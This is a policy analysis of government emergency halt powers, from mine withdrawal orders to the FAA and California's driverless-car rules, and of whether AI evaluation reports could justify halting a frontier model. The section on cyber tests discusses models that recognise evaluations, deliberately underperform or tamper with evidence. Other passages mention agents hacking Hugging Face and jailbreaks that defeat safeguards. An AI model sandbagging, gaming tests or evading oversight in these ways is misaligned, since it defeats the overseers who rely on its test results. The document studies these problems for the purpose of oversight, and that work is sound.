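Federal mine inspectors can stop dangerous work faster than most other officials can. Section 107(a) of the Mine Act, as printed in GovInfo's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, requires an inspector who finds an imminent danger to decide how much of the mine it affects and order people out of that area. A few people may stay, mainly to fix the problem. The order takes effect immediately and lasts until an inspector finds that both the danger and its cause are gone.

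The mine's operator has 30 days to appeal to an independent tribunal, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission. Neither the Commission nor a court may suspend the order before the Commission rules. Miners' representatives can appeal too, for instance to have an order reinstated if they think an inspector lifted it too soon. The Commission is supposed to rule quickly, but *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company*, a case about diesel vehicles whose drivers could not see well, has a 1990 docket number and was not decided until 31 October 1991.

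The Act defines an imminent danger as one that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before anyone can correct it. In *Imminent danger*, Eiter, Hrica and Willmer count 1,821 imminent danger orders at metal and nonmetal mines from 2010 to 2016, about five a week. Of the 797 orders they read from 2013 to 2015, 65% dealt with a single missed precaution. In one, a driver was walking near the edge of a shipping container, more than ten feet up, without fall protection. Another 19% dealt with dangers that took specialised knowledge to recognise, such as enough geology to tell whether a rock face would hold. Findings about AI models also depend on specialised knowledge, but the science behind them is only a few years old.

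Most mine enforcement is milder. In fiscal 2025 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) issued 87,372 citations and orders and took 1,777 "elevated enforcement actions", according to MSHA's *By the Numbers FY 1978-2025*. But after certain serious violations, a similar one within 90 days brings an immediate withdrawal order even if nobody is in imminent danger, as PolicyRisk's *Title 30, §814* explains. MSHA's annual totals leave out orders that a reviewer later cancelled, so they can't show how often inspectors were wrong.

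MSHA can also issue an emergency order because of how a company runs its mine. It issued one to the operator JJ&E over inadequate examinations, recurring hazards and breaches of its ventilation and roof-control plans, according to ISHN's *MSHA announces results of August impact inspections*. JJ&E resumed production after correcting the faults and adopting a compliance plan.

Section 107(b) covers dangers that are not yet imminent. If existing technology can't fix a condition, and nobody can give reasonable assurance that continued mining won't make it an imminent danger, the inspector issues a notice. The Labor Department then investigates, holds a public hearing if anyone with an interest asks for one, and decides whether to close the area. Many findings from AI evaluations would fit this provision better than the emergency one, because a developer may know that its model could help someone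 make a pathogen and have no reliable way to remove that ability. But the procedure is slow enough that a developer could release several models before the hearing ended.

Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers most other workplaces, cannot order anyone to leave. Under the law reproduced in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, the inspector warns the workers and the employer and recommends that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an order. An order granted without first notifying the employer can last no more than five days. According to the National Law Review, OSHA sends an inspector immediately after a complaint of imminent danger, then posts a notice and petitions a court if the employer doesn't correct the hazard. In *Department of Labor v. Nu-Way Products Company Inc* (E.D. Arkansas, 2019), one such petition against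 a pool and spa company ended in an injunction that the company accepted.

The law also lets workers sue if the Secretary arbitrarily fails to act. Workers at Maid-Rite, a meat processor, sued under this provision during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fisher Phillips' *Workers Aim to Outmaneuver OSHA and Seek Court Relief* reports that OSHA's lawyers told the court the workers should file another complaint with the agency. A judge dismissed the suit in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal two years later. People at risk from an AI model might have as much trouble forcing an official to act.

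### Aircraft and accident investigators

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground every aircraft of one type, usually by issuing an airworthiness directive. To issue one, it must find an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. In an emergency, it can issue an order immediately, without notice. A company may challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

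In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after software relying on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed its nose down. The FAA told pilots how to respond and left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on a repair. In an analysis that December, the agency estimated that, without a repair, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March, when the FAA still said it saw no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage pointed to similarities between the crashes.

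The FAA did not ground the Boeing 737 MAX until after a second crash, even though it had a numerical estimate of the danger and its legal test for acting was easier to meet than one requiring imminent catastrophe. Officials had trusted the instructions to pilots to control the danger, much as AI regulators might trust a developer's filters.

The grounding lasted 20 months. To return to service, each aircraft needed new flight-control software, wiring changes, a sensor test and a test flight, and its pilots needed new training. The next grounding was much shorter. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight, and the following day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same panel. Nobody had died, and investigators had not yet established that four bolts were missing. The FAA approved an inspection procedure on 24 January, and passenger flights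 resumed two days later.

When the FAA suspends an airline's or pilot's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, to review whether there really was an emergency. The board has five days to decide that question and must rule on the whole case within 60 days. These deadlines show that specialists outside the regulator can review an emergency order in days, although a single pilot's conduct is usually much easier to assess than an AI model.

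After investigating an accident, the NTSB can only recommend changes. The Secretary of Transportation must respond publicly within 90 days to recommendations made to the department, but may refuse them. Recipients act on roughly four in five recommendations, and the rest can take decades. The board called for automatic train control after a collision in Connecticut in 1969. Congress required it in 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and railways finished installing it in 2020. CAISI and UK AISI have a similar role, but no statutory right to a public response. OpenAI's plan for CAISI would add that right.

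### Medicines and nuclear plants

The FDA can stop a drug at two stages, the first of which is before any human trial. The company sends the agency its plans and waits 30 days. The trial may then begin unless the FDA has imposed a clinical hold, which it can do by telephone. The grounds for a hold on an early trial include an unreasonable and significant risk to volunteers and too little information to judge the risk. The head of the responsible FDA division decides whether to impose a hold, and the agency has 30 days to answer once the company has addressed every objection. In 2013 the FDA put about 9% of new applications on hold.

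A hold can also interrupt research already under way. Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. In January 2000 the FDA stopped every gene-therapy trial at the institute involved, after finding that researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers.

The Secretary of Health can immediately suspend approval of a drug already on sale on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". Congress did not let the Secretary delegate this decision. Joseph Califano is the only Secretary to have used the power. In July 1977 he suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a build-up of acid in the blood, which killed about half of the patients who developed it. A consumer group had petitioned for the suspension three months earlier. More than 300,000 Americans were taking the drug, so Califano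 allowed 90 days for doctors to move them to other treatments and let a few patients continue under research rules. Doctors and patients who wanted to keep phenformin sued, but a federal judge refused to block the order. The FDA withdrew approval permanently in 1978.

FDA regulations allow officials to declare an imminent hazard at any point in the chain of events leading to harm, even before anyone is injured. Although it comes from a different law, this precedent would help a Secretary of Commerce who acted early under the FRONTIER Act to justify reading "imminent" broadly. The 90-day delay in withdrawing the diabetes drug would be harder to copy. A slow withdrawal protects patients, but if the danger is a jailbreak that attackers can use, the delay gives them three more months to use it.

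The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order an immediate shutdown if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if a violation is wilful. In March 1987 it learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, and about a week later it ordered the plant to stay shut. The NRC objected to the people running the reactors, above all the managers who had tolerated the sleeping. There had been no accident or new technical fault. The NRC allowed the first reactor to restart in April 1989, after the company had replaced senior managers, retrained operators and satisfied the commission that supervision had improved.

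Under the NRC's current rules, a company can ask a licensing board to cancel the immediate effect of an order that lacks "adequate evidence". The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase without defining it. Congress could copy the NRC's definition, which is reasonably trustworthy information that would persuade a cautious person that the charges are true and the order is necessary.

### Driverless cars in California

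California's Department of Motor Vehicles directly regulates one form of AI, driverless cars. Until 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and by June of that year it had acted against just two manufacturers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

In 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign after a tiny rounding error switched off its driving system. The company corrected the code, and by late 2022 it could test again with a safety driver. In August 2023, cars from Cruise, owned by General Motors, blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV thought taking away Cruise's permit was too drastic, so it got the company to agree to halve its fleet.

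On 2 October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her another 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information (California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023)). Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reports Cruise's reply that it had shown officials the full video. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had five days to challenge it, according to the Times of San Diego. Cruise had to regain officials' trust rather than just repair some code, as Pony.ai had. It never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

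The autonomous-vehicle rules that took effect in April 2026 give the California DMV more choices. It can reduce a fleet, ban certain roads or hours, or require a person in the car. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, and the restriction stays in force meanwhile. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or one of the department's employees, so the review is not independent. The DMV can also suspend a permit, normally with 30 days' notice, if a company ignores a request for information.

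The department used its new powers against Waymo. Three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways throughout the state, though they could still use city streets. *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (KQED, 2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite restrictions and corrective action after similar incidents in May. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that nobody had been hurt and that there had been no collision near the construction site.

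Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The figure covers all the cars' driverless miles, so it is little evidence of how safely they drive through freeway construction zones. Before the cars return to freeways, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but it has not set a date or announced a pass mark.

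| Power | Usual trigger | What officials must show | Who decides, and when it binds | Who reviews it | What allows a restart | Use and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine withdrawal order | Inspection | Death or serious harm is reasonably likely before anyone can fix the condition | Inspector; at once | Independent commission, on appeal within 30 days | Inspector finds the danger and its cause gone | 1,821 orders at metal and nonmetal mines, 2010–2016 |
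| Workplace restraining order | Complaint or inspection | A similar danger that ordinary enforcement is too slow to remove | Federal judge, at the Labor Secretary's request; once granted | Higher courts; five-day limit if the employer had no notice | Employer removes the danger, or the order ends | Nu-Way: agreed injunction, 2019 |
| Aircraft grounding | Accident or defect report | Unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the design, or an emergency | FAA; can be at once | Federal appeals court, on petition within 60 days | Aircraft passes an approved repair or inspection | 737 MAX: 20 months; 737-9: 20 days |
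| Clinical hold | Trial plan or safety report | Unreasonable risk to volunteers, or too little information | FDA division head; at once | Senior FDA officials | Company answers every objection | About 9% of new applications in 2013 |
| Suspension of a drug's approval | Safety evidence or petition | Imminent hazard to public health | Health Secretary in person; can be at once | Expedited hearing, then courts | Company wins the hearing | Once: phenformin, 1977, which never returned |
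| Nuclear shutdown | Inspection, report or tip | Public safety requires it, or a violation is wilful | NRC; can be at once | Licensing board, then courts | NRC accepts the company's corrections | Peach Bottom: about two years |
| Driverless-car restriction | Crash, incident or police report | Imminent hazard | California DMV; at once | DMV hearing within 21 days of a request | Company shows it has fixed the problem | Cruise: permanent in effect; Waymo: no end date |
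| Accident recommendation | Accident | No legal test | NTSB; never binds | None | Nothing to restart | Recipients act on about four in five |

### What would carry over to AI

Regulators in these industries require companies to report safety problems. A nuclear plant must tell the NRC of a declared emergency within an hour. An aircraft manufacturer has 24 hours to report certain failures and defects, and a drug company has seven days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that its trial drug may have caused. Aviation crews can also report problems confidentially.

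One FDA rule is an especially close model for the reporting rule that AI regulators lack. A company testing a drug has 15 days to report an animal or laboratory finding that suggests a significant risk to people, even if no volunteer has fallen ill. A dangerous-capability evaluation provides the same kind of evidence, because it can reveal a risk before anyone is hurt. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to report alarming results from an uplift trial to the government within about two weeks, whether or not they planned to release the model. California's 2026 rules similarly require driverless-car companies to report cars stranded in traffic. Before then, the DMV heard about these cars through social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly.

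Some regulators also have an agreed numerical benchmark for risk. Aviation engineers aim to keep the chance of a catastrophic system failure to about one in a billion flight hours, and the NRC uses a benchmark of one reactor-core accident in 10,000 years of operation. Mine inspectors can act without a number because they can recognise hazards such as a missing harness. AI regulators could start the same way, with a published list of conditions that justify a restriction, such as model weights on a server that outsiders can reach, or a public jailbreak that unlocks a named dangerous task. The list would miss novel dangers, but officials could act on the obvious ones without first estimating the odds of a catastrophe.

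Narrower remedies probably make officials more willing to act. When California could only take away a permit, it bargained with Cruise over the size of its fleet. Within seven months of gaining the power to impose narrower restrictions, it used one against Waymo. That is a single case, and Waymo might have faced a suspension under the old rules too. Still, it's easier for an official to ban freeway driving than to shut down a service that carries more than a million passengers a month. For AI, narrower remedies include cutting off foreign users, requiring identity checks or switching off a model's ability to act on the internet. But these work only if the developer can restrict the specific users or functions an order covers. In June 2026, Anthropic had to shut out everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

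The length of a halt depends on how precisely someone can describe the repair. The 737-9 returned after 20 days because airlines could inspect a panel and its bolts. Halts lasted longer for the MAX, which needed a redesign, and for Peach Bottom, which needed managers the NRC trusted. Fable 5's halt was short, at 18 days, because the fault was in a filter that Anthropic could retrain. A developer that had lost control of a model, or misled officials about one, should expect a much longer halt. Officials can shorten the wait by stating the conditions for restarting when they issue the order, and by promising to answer within a fixed time, as the FDA does.

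None of this requires a general licence for AI developers. Airlines, nuclear plants and robotaxi companies hold licences or permits that officials can suspend, but MSHA doesn't license mines. It approves particular plans, such as those for ventilation. Its inspectors also visit regularly, so the person who issues an emergency order often knows the site, whereas the US Secretary of Commerce has no inspectors inside AI companies.

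### Where the comparison breaks down

No regulator has decided what score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is too high. UK AISI could count how often Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network, but it had no agreed limit to compare the count with. Publishing details of an AI hazard can also make it worse. MSHA's *107(a) Orders Data Set* lists imminent-danger orders since 2000, with the mine and operator, and publishing them doesn't make the mines more dangerous. But an equally detailed public order about a jailbreak could teach attackers how to use it, so officials would have to withhold some of their reasons, which would make the order harder to check.

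AI regulators also have few accidents to learn from. Even for driverless cars, a young technology, regulators have data from millions of miles of driving and, by the State Assembly's count, 218 reported injury crashes since 2021. No AI catastrophe has occurred, but that is limited evidence of safety. If developers had released 30 frontier models without a catastrophe, and each model had carried the same risk, regulators could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 10% per model. The record would still be consistent with a 5% risk per model, which would be intolerable.

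Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so officials would seldom use a power to halt development and would get little practice. If a mine inspector wrongly closes part of a quarry, one operator loses some production, and the Commission's ruling guides the next inspector. A wrong order against a leading AI developer could disrupt thousands of businesses and become a political dispute within hours. Aviation also has very few large manufacturers, which makes the 737 MAX a discouraging precedent. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and it was among the last major regulators to ground the aircraft.

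The FAA could find every Boeing 737 MAX it grounded because each one had a registration number and needed a runway. Joseph Califano, the U.S. health secretary who suspended the diabetes drug phenformin, could expect supplies to run out once pharmacies stopped restocking it. AI model weights can be copied in full and don't wear out, so officials may never know whether they have found every copy.

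## Whether an evaluation report can justify an emergency finding

An official who orders an emergency halt needs a reason that the company and a court can check. The reason could be that a model crossed a capability threshold in tests, that someone showed its safeguards fail, or that it has already caused harm or escaped its operator's control. Evaluation reports mostly cover the first two, and they are weaker evidence of imminent danger than an alarming score can make them seem.

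### What each trigger proves

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the testers have shown that it can do something dangerous under test conditions. One success is enough to prove this, but failures are weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, since the testers may have prompted it poorly or stopped too soon.

Even when a model clearly succeeds at a dangerous task in an evaluation, the result is weak evidence about when anyone will be hurt. An attacker would still have to reach the model, get past its safeguards and obtain whatever it can't supply, such as laboratory equipment. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen may pose no immediate danger if it runs only on a developer's well-guarded computers.

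Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to keep selling a model that crosses the threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, while maintaining filters, account controls and protection against theft, as it did with Claude Opus 5.5. If crossing the threshold were enough for an emergency order, officials would have to stop models like Opus 5.5 even when their safeguards worked.

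A failed safeguard is better evidence of imminence, because people already have access to the model and anyone who learns the technique can use it the same day. It is also the easiest finding to check, since a second tester can often repeat a jailbreak within hours. Officials must still determine whether the model's answers are dangerous, which Anthropic and the government disputed in June 2026. The jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5 was more worrying in one respect, because it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Skilled testers get past most safeguards, however, so a rule that halted a model after any jailbreak would leave few on the market. An official needs to know how many dangerous tasks the jailbreak makes possible and how much skill it takes.

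Once an AI system has caused actual harm or escaped control, officials no longer have to argue about whether a test was realistic. But this evidence comes late, and it doesn't prove that more harm will follow. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, METR conducted a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. An official would need a similar investigation to learn whether the cause was still present. If OpenAI had already isolated the faulty test system, the hack would be a good reason to penalise the company but a poor reason to halt development.

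The case for an order before anyone is hurt is strongest when a model has a dangerous capability and its safeguards have failed. Suppose an evaluation report shows that a model gives novices substantial help with a known biological weapon, and that a jailbreak posted online lets any customer get that help. Officials still could not name an attacker, but they shouldn't have to, just as a mine inspector who finds an unguarded drop doesn't have to predict which miner will fall.

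### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good test will raise many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose developers release 20 models and one is dangerous. Suppose also that a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. On average it will flag 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 harmless ones, so only about a third of its alarms will be right.

An official could ask for a second test with the same error rates and act only if both tests flag the model. If the tests' errors are independent, both will flag an average of 0.19 harmless models, and about 81% of the models they both flag will be dangerous. But each test misses 10% of dangerous models, so requiring both to flag a model raises the share missed to 19%. Acting when either test flags a model would miss only 1% of dangerous models, but it would flag an average of 3.6 harmless ones.

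Real tests are unlikely to be independent. Two evaluators may use the same public questions, or both may wrongly assume that an attacker could easily get some piece of equipment. They may also rely on the same misleading information from the developer. Suppose that a harmless model flagged by one test has a 50% chance of being flagged by the other, instead of 10%, and that the tests' misses overlap to the same degree. Then nearly one harmless model in the 20 releases fails both tests, and fewer than half of the models that fail both are dangerous.

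| Rule for acting | Chance of catching the dangerous model | Harmless models flagged, out of 19 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test raises an alarm | 90% | 1.9 | 32% |
| Both of two independent tests do | 81% | 0.19 | 81% |
| Both of two tests with overlapping errors do | 85% | 0.95 | 47% |
| Either of two independent tests does | 99% | 3.6 | 22% |

A second opinion is most useful when it comes from people who used different methods and saw different evidence. If a red team has found that a model can plan an attack, an official would learn more from a trial with novices than from another red team.

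The results also depend on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If one model in 100 were dangerous, only 8% of the alarms from a single test would be correct, but if one in ten were, half would be. The error rates are just as uncertain. Doctors can check a screening test against the patients who later fall ill, but if officials halt a model and nothing happens, they can't tell whether they prevented a disaster or stopped a harmless product.

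A one-in-three chance that a model is dangerous would justify a few days' delay to run another test, but it would be poor grounds for keeping the model off the market for months. Officials should therefore need stronger evidence for longer halts, and a short halt should be used to run a test that could show the initial finding was wrong.

### The trial with 153 novices

The most realistic public evidence on biology comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to the best models of mid-2025, with the filters against dangerous questions switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for building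 a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, received no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even that difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

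Those models had done very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts. The trial is good evidence that such scores overstate how much a novice gains in a real laboratory. Participants often got wrong gene sequences from the models and could not spot the mistakes, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. An official who based an emergency finding on a benchmark score alone would ignore this difference between test scores and what novices gain in the laboratory.

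The trial does not give a developer proof of safety either. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but so few people did that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, though a determined attacker would probably learn to do so. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested are now well over a year old.

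Time is another obstacle. The sessions ended on 22 August 2025, but the paper is dated 18 February 2026, and developers had released newer models by then. Even without the analysis, the eight weeks of sessions lasted longer than the 45 days allowed for a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, so officials could not start such a trial after an alarm and get the results before the order lapsed. They would need trials already running on each new generation of models. They could then use quicker methods, such as expert red-teaming, to judge whether the latest model was much more capable than the one in the last trial.

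### Cyber tests, and models that recognise a test

Cyber evaluations have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Testers can run them in days and repeat them cheaply, and the outcome is clear because the model either takes over the target network or doesn't. But the samples are small. Claude Mythos Preview took over UK AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

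That uncertainty matters less for an emergency finding than it seems, because an attacker can try many targets. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten attempts on similar networks would produce at least one success 97% of the time. At 7% per attempt, the chance of at least one success would still be about 50%. The newer version's 6 successes in 10 attempts aren't enough to show statistically that it was better than the first version, but either version's result shows that the ability exists.

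It is harder to infer a risk of catastrophe from break-ins on a small, undefended simulated network. An official would have to explain how such break-ins could together cause mass casualties or enormous losses. Evidence that hospitals or water companies run similar networks would help, but it would have to come from the agencies that know those networks, because the model's test results don't include it.

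Evaluators also have to consider whether a model behaves differently when tested. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot guarantee it will keep sabotage risks low, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. According to a PulseAugur summary, METR raised a related concern in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, that a model's awareness of being evaluated could weaken assessments of its alignment.

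A model's ability to recognise tests mostly undermines reassuring results. The model might behave well only during the test, or deliberately perform below its ability. If it passes several similar tests because it recognised them all, their agreement adds little evidence. Alarming results are less affected, though a model might act recklessly because it has correctly worked out that the target is fake. An official should want to know whether it would do the same with a real target.

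Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, if the developer lets them see it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Because AI systems may come to do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the industry recommendations in Anthropic's policy also call for careful analysis of whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

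### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had crossed a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research before any model had shown the capability. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research.

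The policy defines doubling as a year in which AI makes as much progress as it would normally make in two. If a normal year made models nine times better by some measure, a doubled year would make them 81 times better. Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration. The company can meet this test if it observes or expects the doubling.

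Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to study how fast its models were improving. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on a combined benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain.

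The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind the report. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from it, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a description of how a company doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to more than one interpretation, according to METR, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

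Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold by the summer was a close call. METR calculated that the company's private risk report for August implied an acceleration of 1.97 by one measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models in use on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded after reading the later assessment that the threshold had been crossed, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

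On 9 November Anthropic published a system card stating that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Anthropic has not said publicly which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

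A company that waits for benchmark scores to prove an acceleration will learn of it only after the research that caused it is over, so it makes sense for Anthropic to act on a forecast when the consequences are mild. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, meeting the threshold commits the company to pursue the goals in its safety roadmap, such as better security research, logs of all critical AI development, and tests of its models' alignment. It does not commit Anthropic to pause. A government would need much better evidence to halt research at the same threshold than a company needs to keep more complete records.

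### What an institute could conclude from it

CAISI could use the published assessment to advise ministers, or its own Commerce Secretary, that Anthropic's progress has probably become about twice as fast and that AI is probably the main cause. It could add that Anthropic considers its own threshold met. These conclusions come from a named evaluator with unusual access, and Anthropic has reasons not to exaggerate the risks of its research to investors.

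The assessment could not support a finding of imminent catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act. Faster research is not itself a catastrophe, nor is it one of the ways a catastrophe must come about to count under the bill. METR judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, even though it thought they might have crossed the threshold. An emergency order would also have to name a model, and a judgment that the threshold has been met doesn't identify one if it is based on an expectation.

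The missing evidence is also a legal problem, because an agency must show a rational connection between the facts and its decision. A Secretary who cited METR's conclusion without having seen the redacted evidence would struggle to explain that connection, especially since METR itself is so uncertain. American courts do let agencies rely on written expert opinions. In *Richardson v. Perales*, a 1971 disability case, the Supreme Court allowed an agency to use reports from doctors who had not testified, partly because the claimant could have summoned them for questioning.

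In national-security cases, officials usually hold evidence that the company has never seen. Here the company holds the evaluation evidence, and officials would have to obtain it. Once they had, they could easily meet the FRONTIER Act's duty to show a developer the information behind an order, because the developer would already have it.

The assessment gives officials good grounds to ask for more evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so an institute could request particular items without guessing what exists. CAISI can only ask, but Congress could issue a subpoena, as Mowshowitz and the journalist Kelsey Piper have urged, and the European Commission can demand information about models sold in the EU. If Anthropic refused a lawful request, officials could reasonably give its reassurances less weight, but the refusal wouldn't prove that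 a catastrophe was near.

### Whether a power to halt discourages testing

Some opponents of a halt power expect companies to test less, or report less of what they find, if a bad result could get a product halted. In a hypothetical case, a model earns its developer $50 million a day, and an optional test has a 5% chance of leading to an 18-day halt. The halt would cost $900 million, so the test would cost the developer an average of $45 million, plus the testers' fees.

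A law could make the test compulsory, but the developer would still influence how thorough it was, because it could allow the model fewer attempts or less computing time. A lower token limit in UK AISI's tests would have made Mythos Preview look less capable. The developer's staff could also discuss a worrying result by phone and leave it out of the records.

Uplift trials are especially easy to weaken. If a law allowed a halt only after a statistically significant effect, a developer could reduce the chance of a halt by running a small trial. Even with 153 people, Hong and colleagues would have missed a doubling of the odds nearly two times in three. Officials could instead set a minimum trial size, or require the developer to show that even the upper end of the plausible range for the effect would be tolerable. Under the second rule, a larger trial would help the developer by narrowing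 that range.

Evidence is mixed on whether companies have become less open since June 2026, when the government showed that it could block a model. Two months after the order, Anthropic let METR begin its investigation, and METR called the company's offer of access unprecedented. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic was already sharing unredacted drafts of its risk reports with METR in 2025, and the order does not seem to have ended that practice. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July. But METR has no power to halt anything, and Anthropic could decide what METR published. A company might be just as open with a private evaluator and more guarded with the Commerce Department.

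Anthropic was also less candid in public than in private. In its August risk report, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it added that the true figure was plausibly above two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. No American official had a clear power to halt Anthropic's research over that figure, so fear of a halt is unlikely to explain the difference. Competition and the planned share sale could explain the company's caution.

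Earlier reports also had weaknesses that a reader outside the company would have struggled to find. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and vaguely framed questions. The government had not yet blocked any model, so companies can produce weak evidence even when a halt power is not the cause. Outside reviewers with access can catch these weaknesses.

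The securities filings suggest that legal liability for omissions could be one remedy. In its original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and on 10 November it declared the threshold met. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. American law lets investors sue over misleading statements in a share prospectus, so leaving out an important fact can be expensive. The filings don't explain the changes, but they show that a company may disclose unfavourable information when the law penalises leaving it out.

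Fines would have to be large to deter developers from hiding safety results. If disclosing a result would cost a developer $900 million and it thinks it has a 20% chance of getting caught hiding it, the fine would need to exceed $4.5 billion to make disclosure the better financial choice. California's maximum is $1 million. Under European law, a developer with $40 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.2 billion, which would be enough only if the chance of discovery were above 75%. Lawmakers could raise the fines, but making discovery likely would probably be a more effective deterrent, and employees are the people most likely to know what a company has hidden.

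### Whistleblowers and confidential reports

California's protection for employees who report a specific and substantial danger may not cover someone who reports a dishonestly weak test. An engineer who saw a manager cut a model's computing time to keep its score down might not know whether the model was dangerous, because the manager made the cut to avoid finding out. A better law would also protect employees who report that someone hid or distorted an evaluation.

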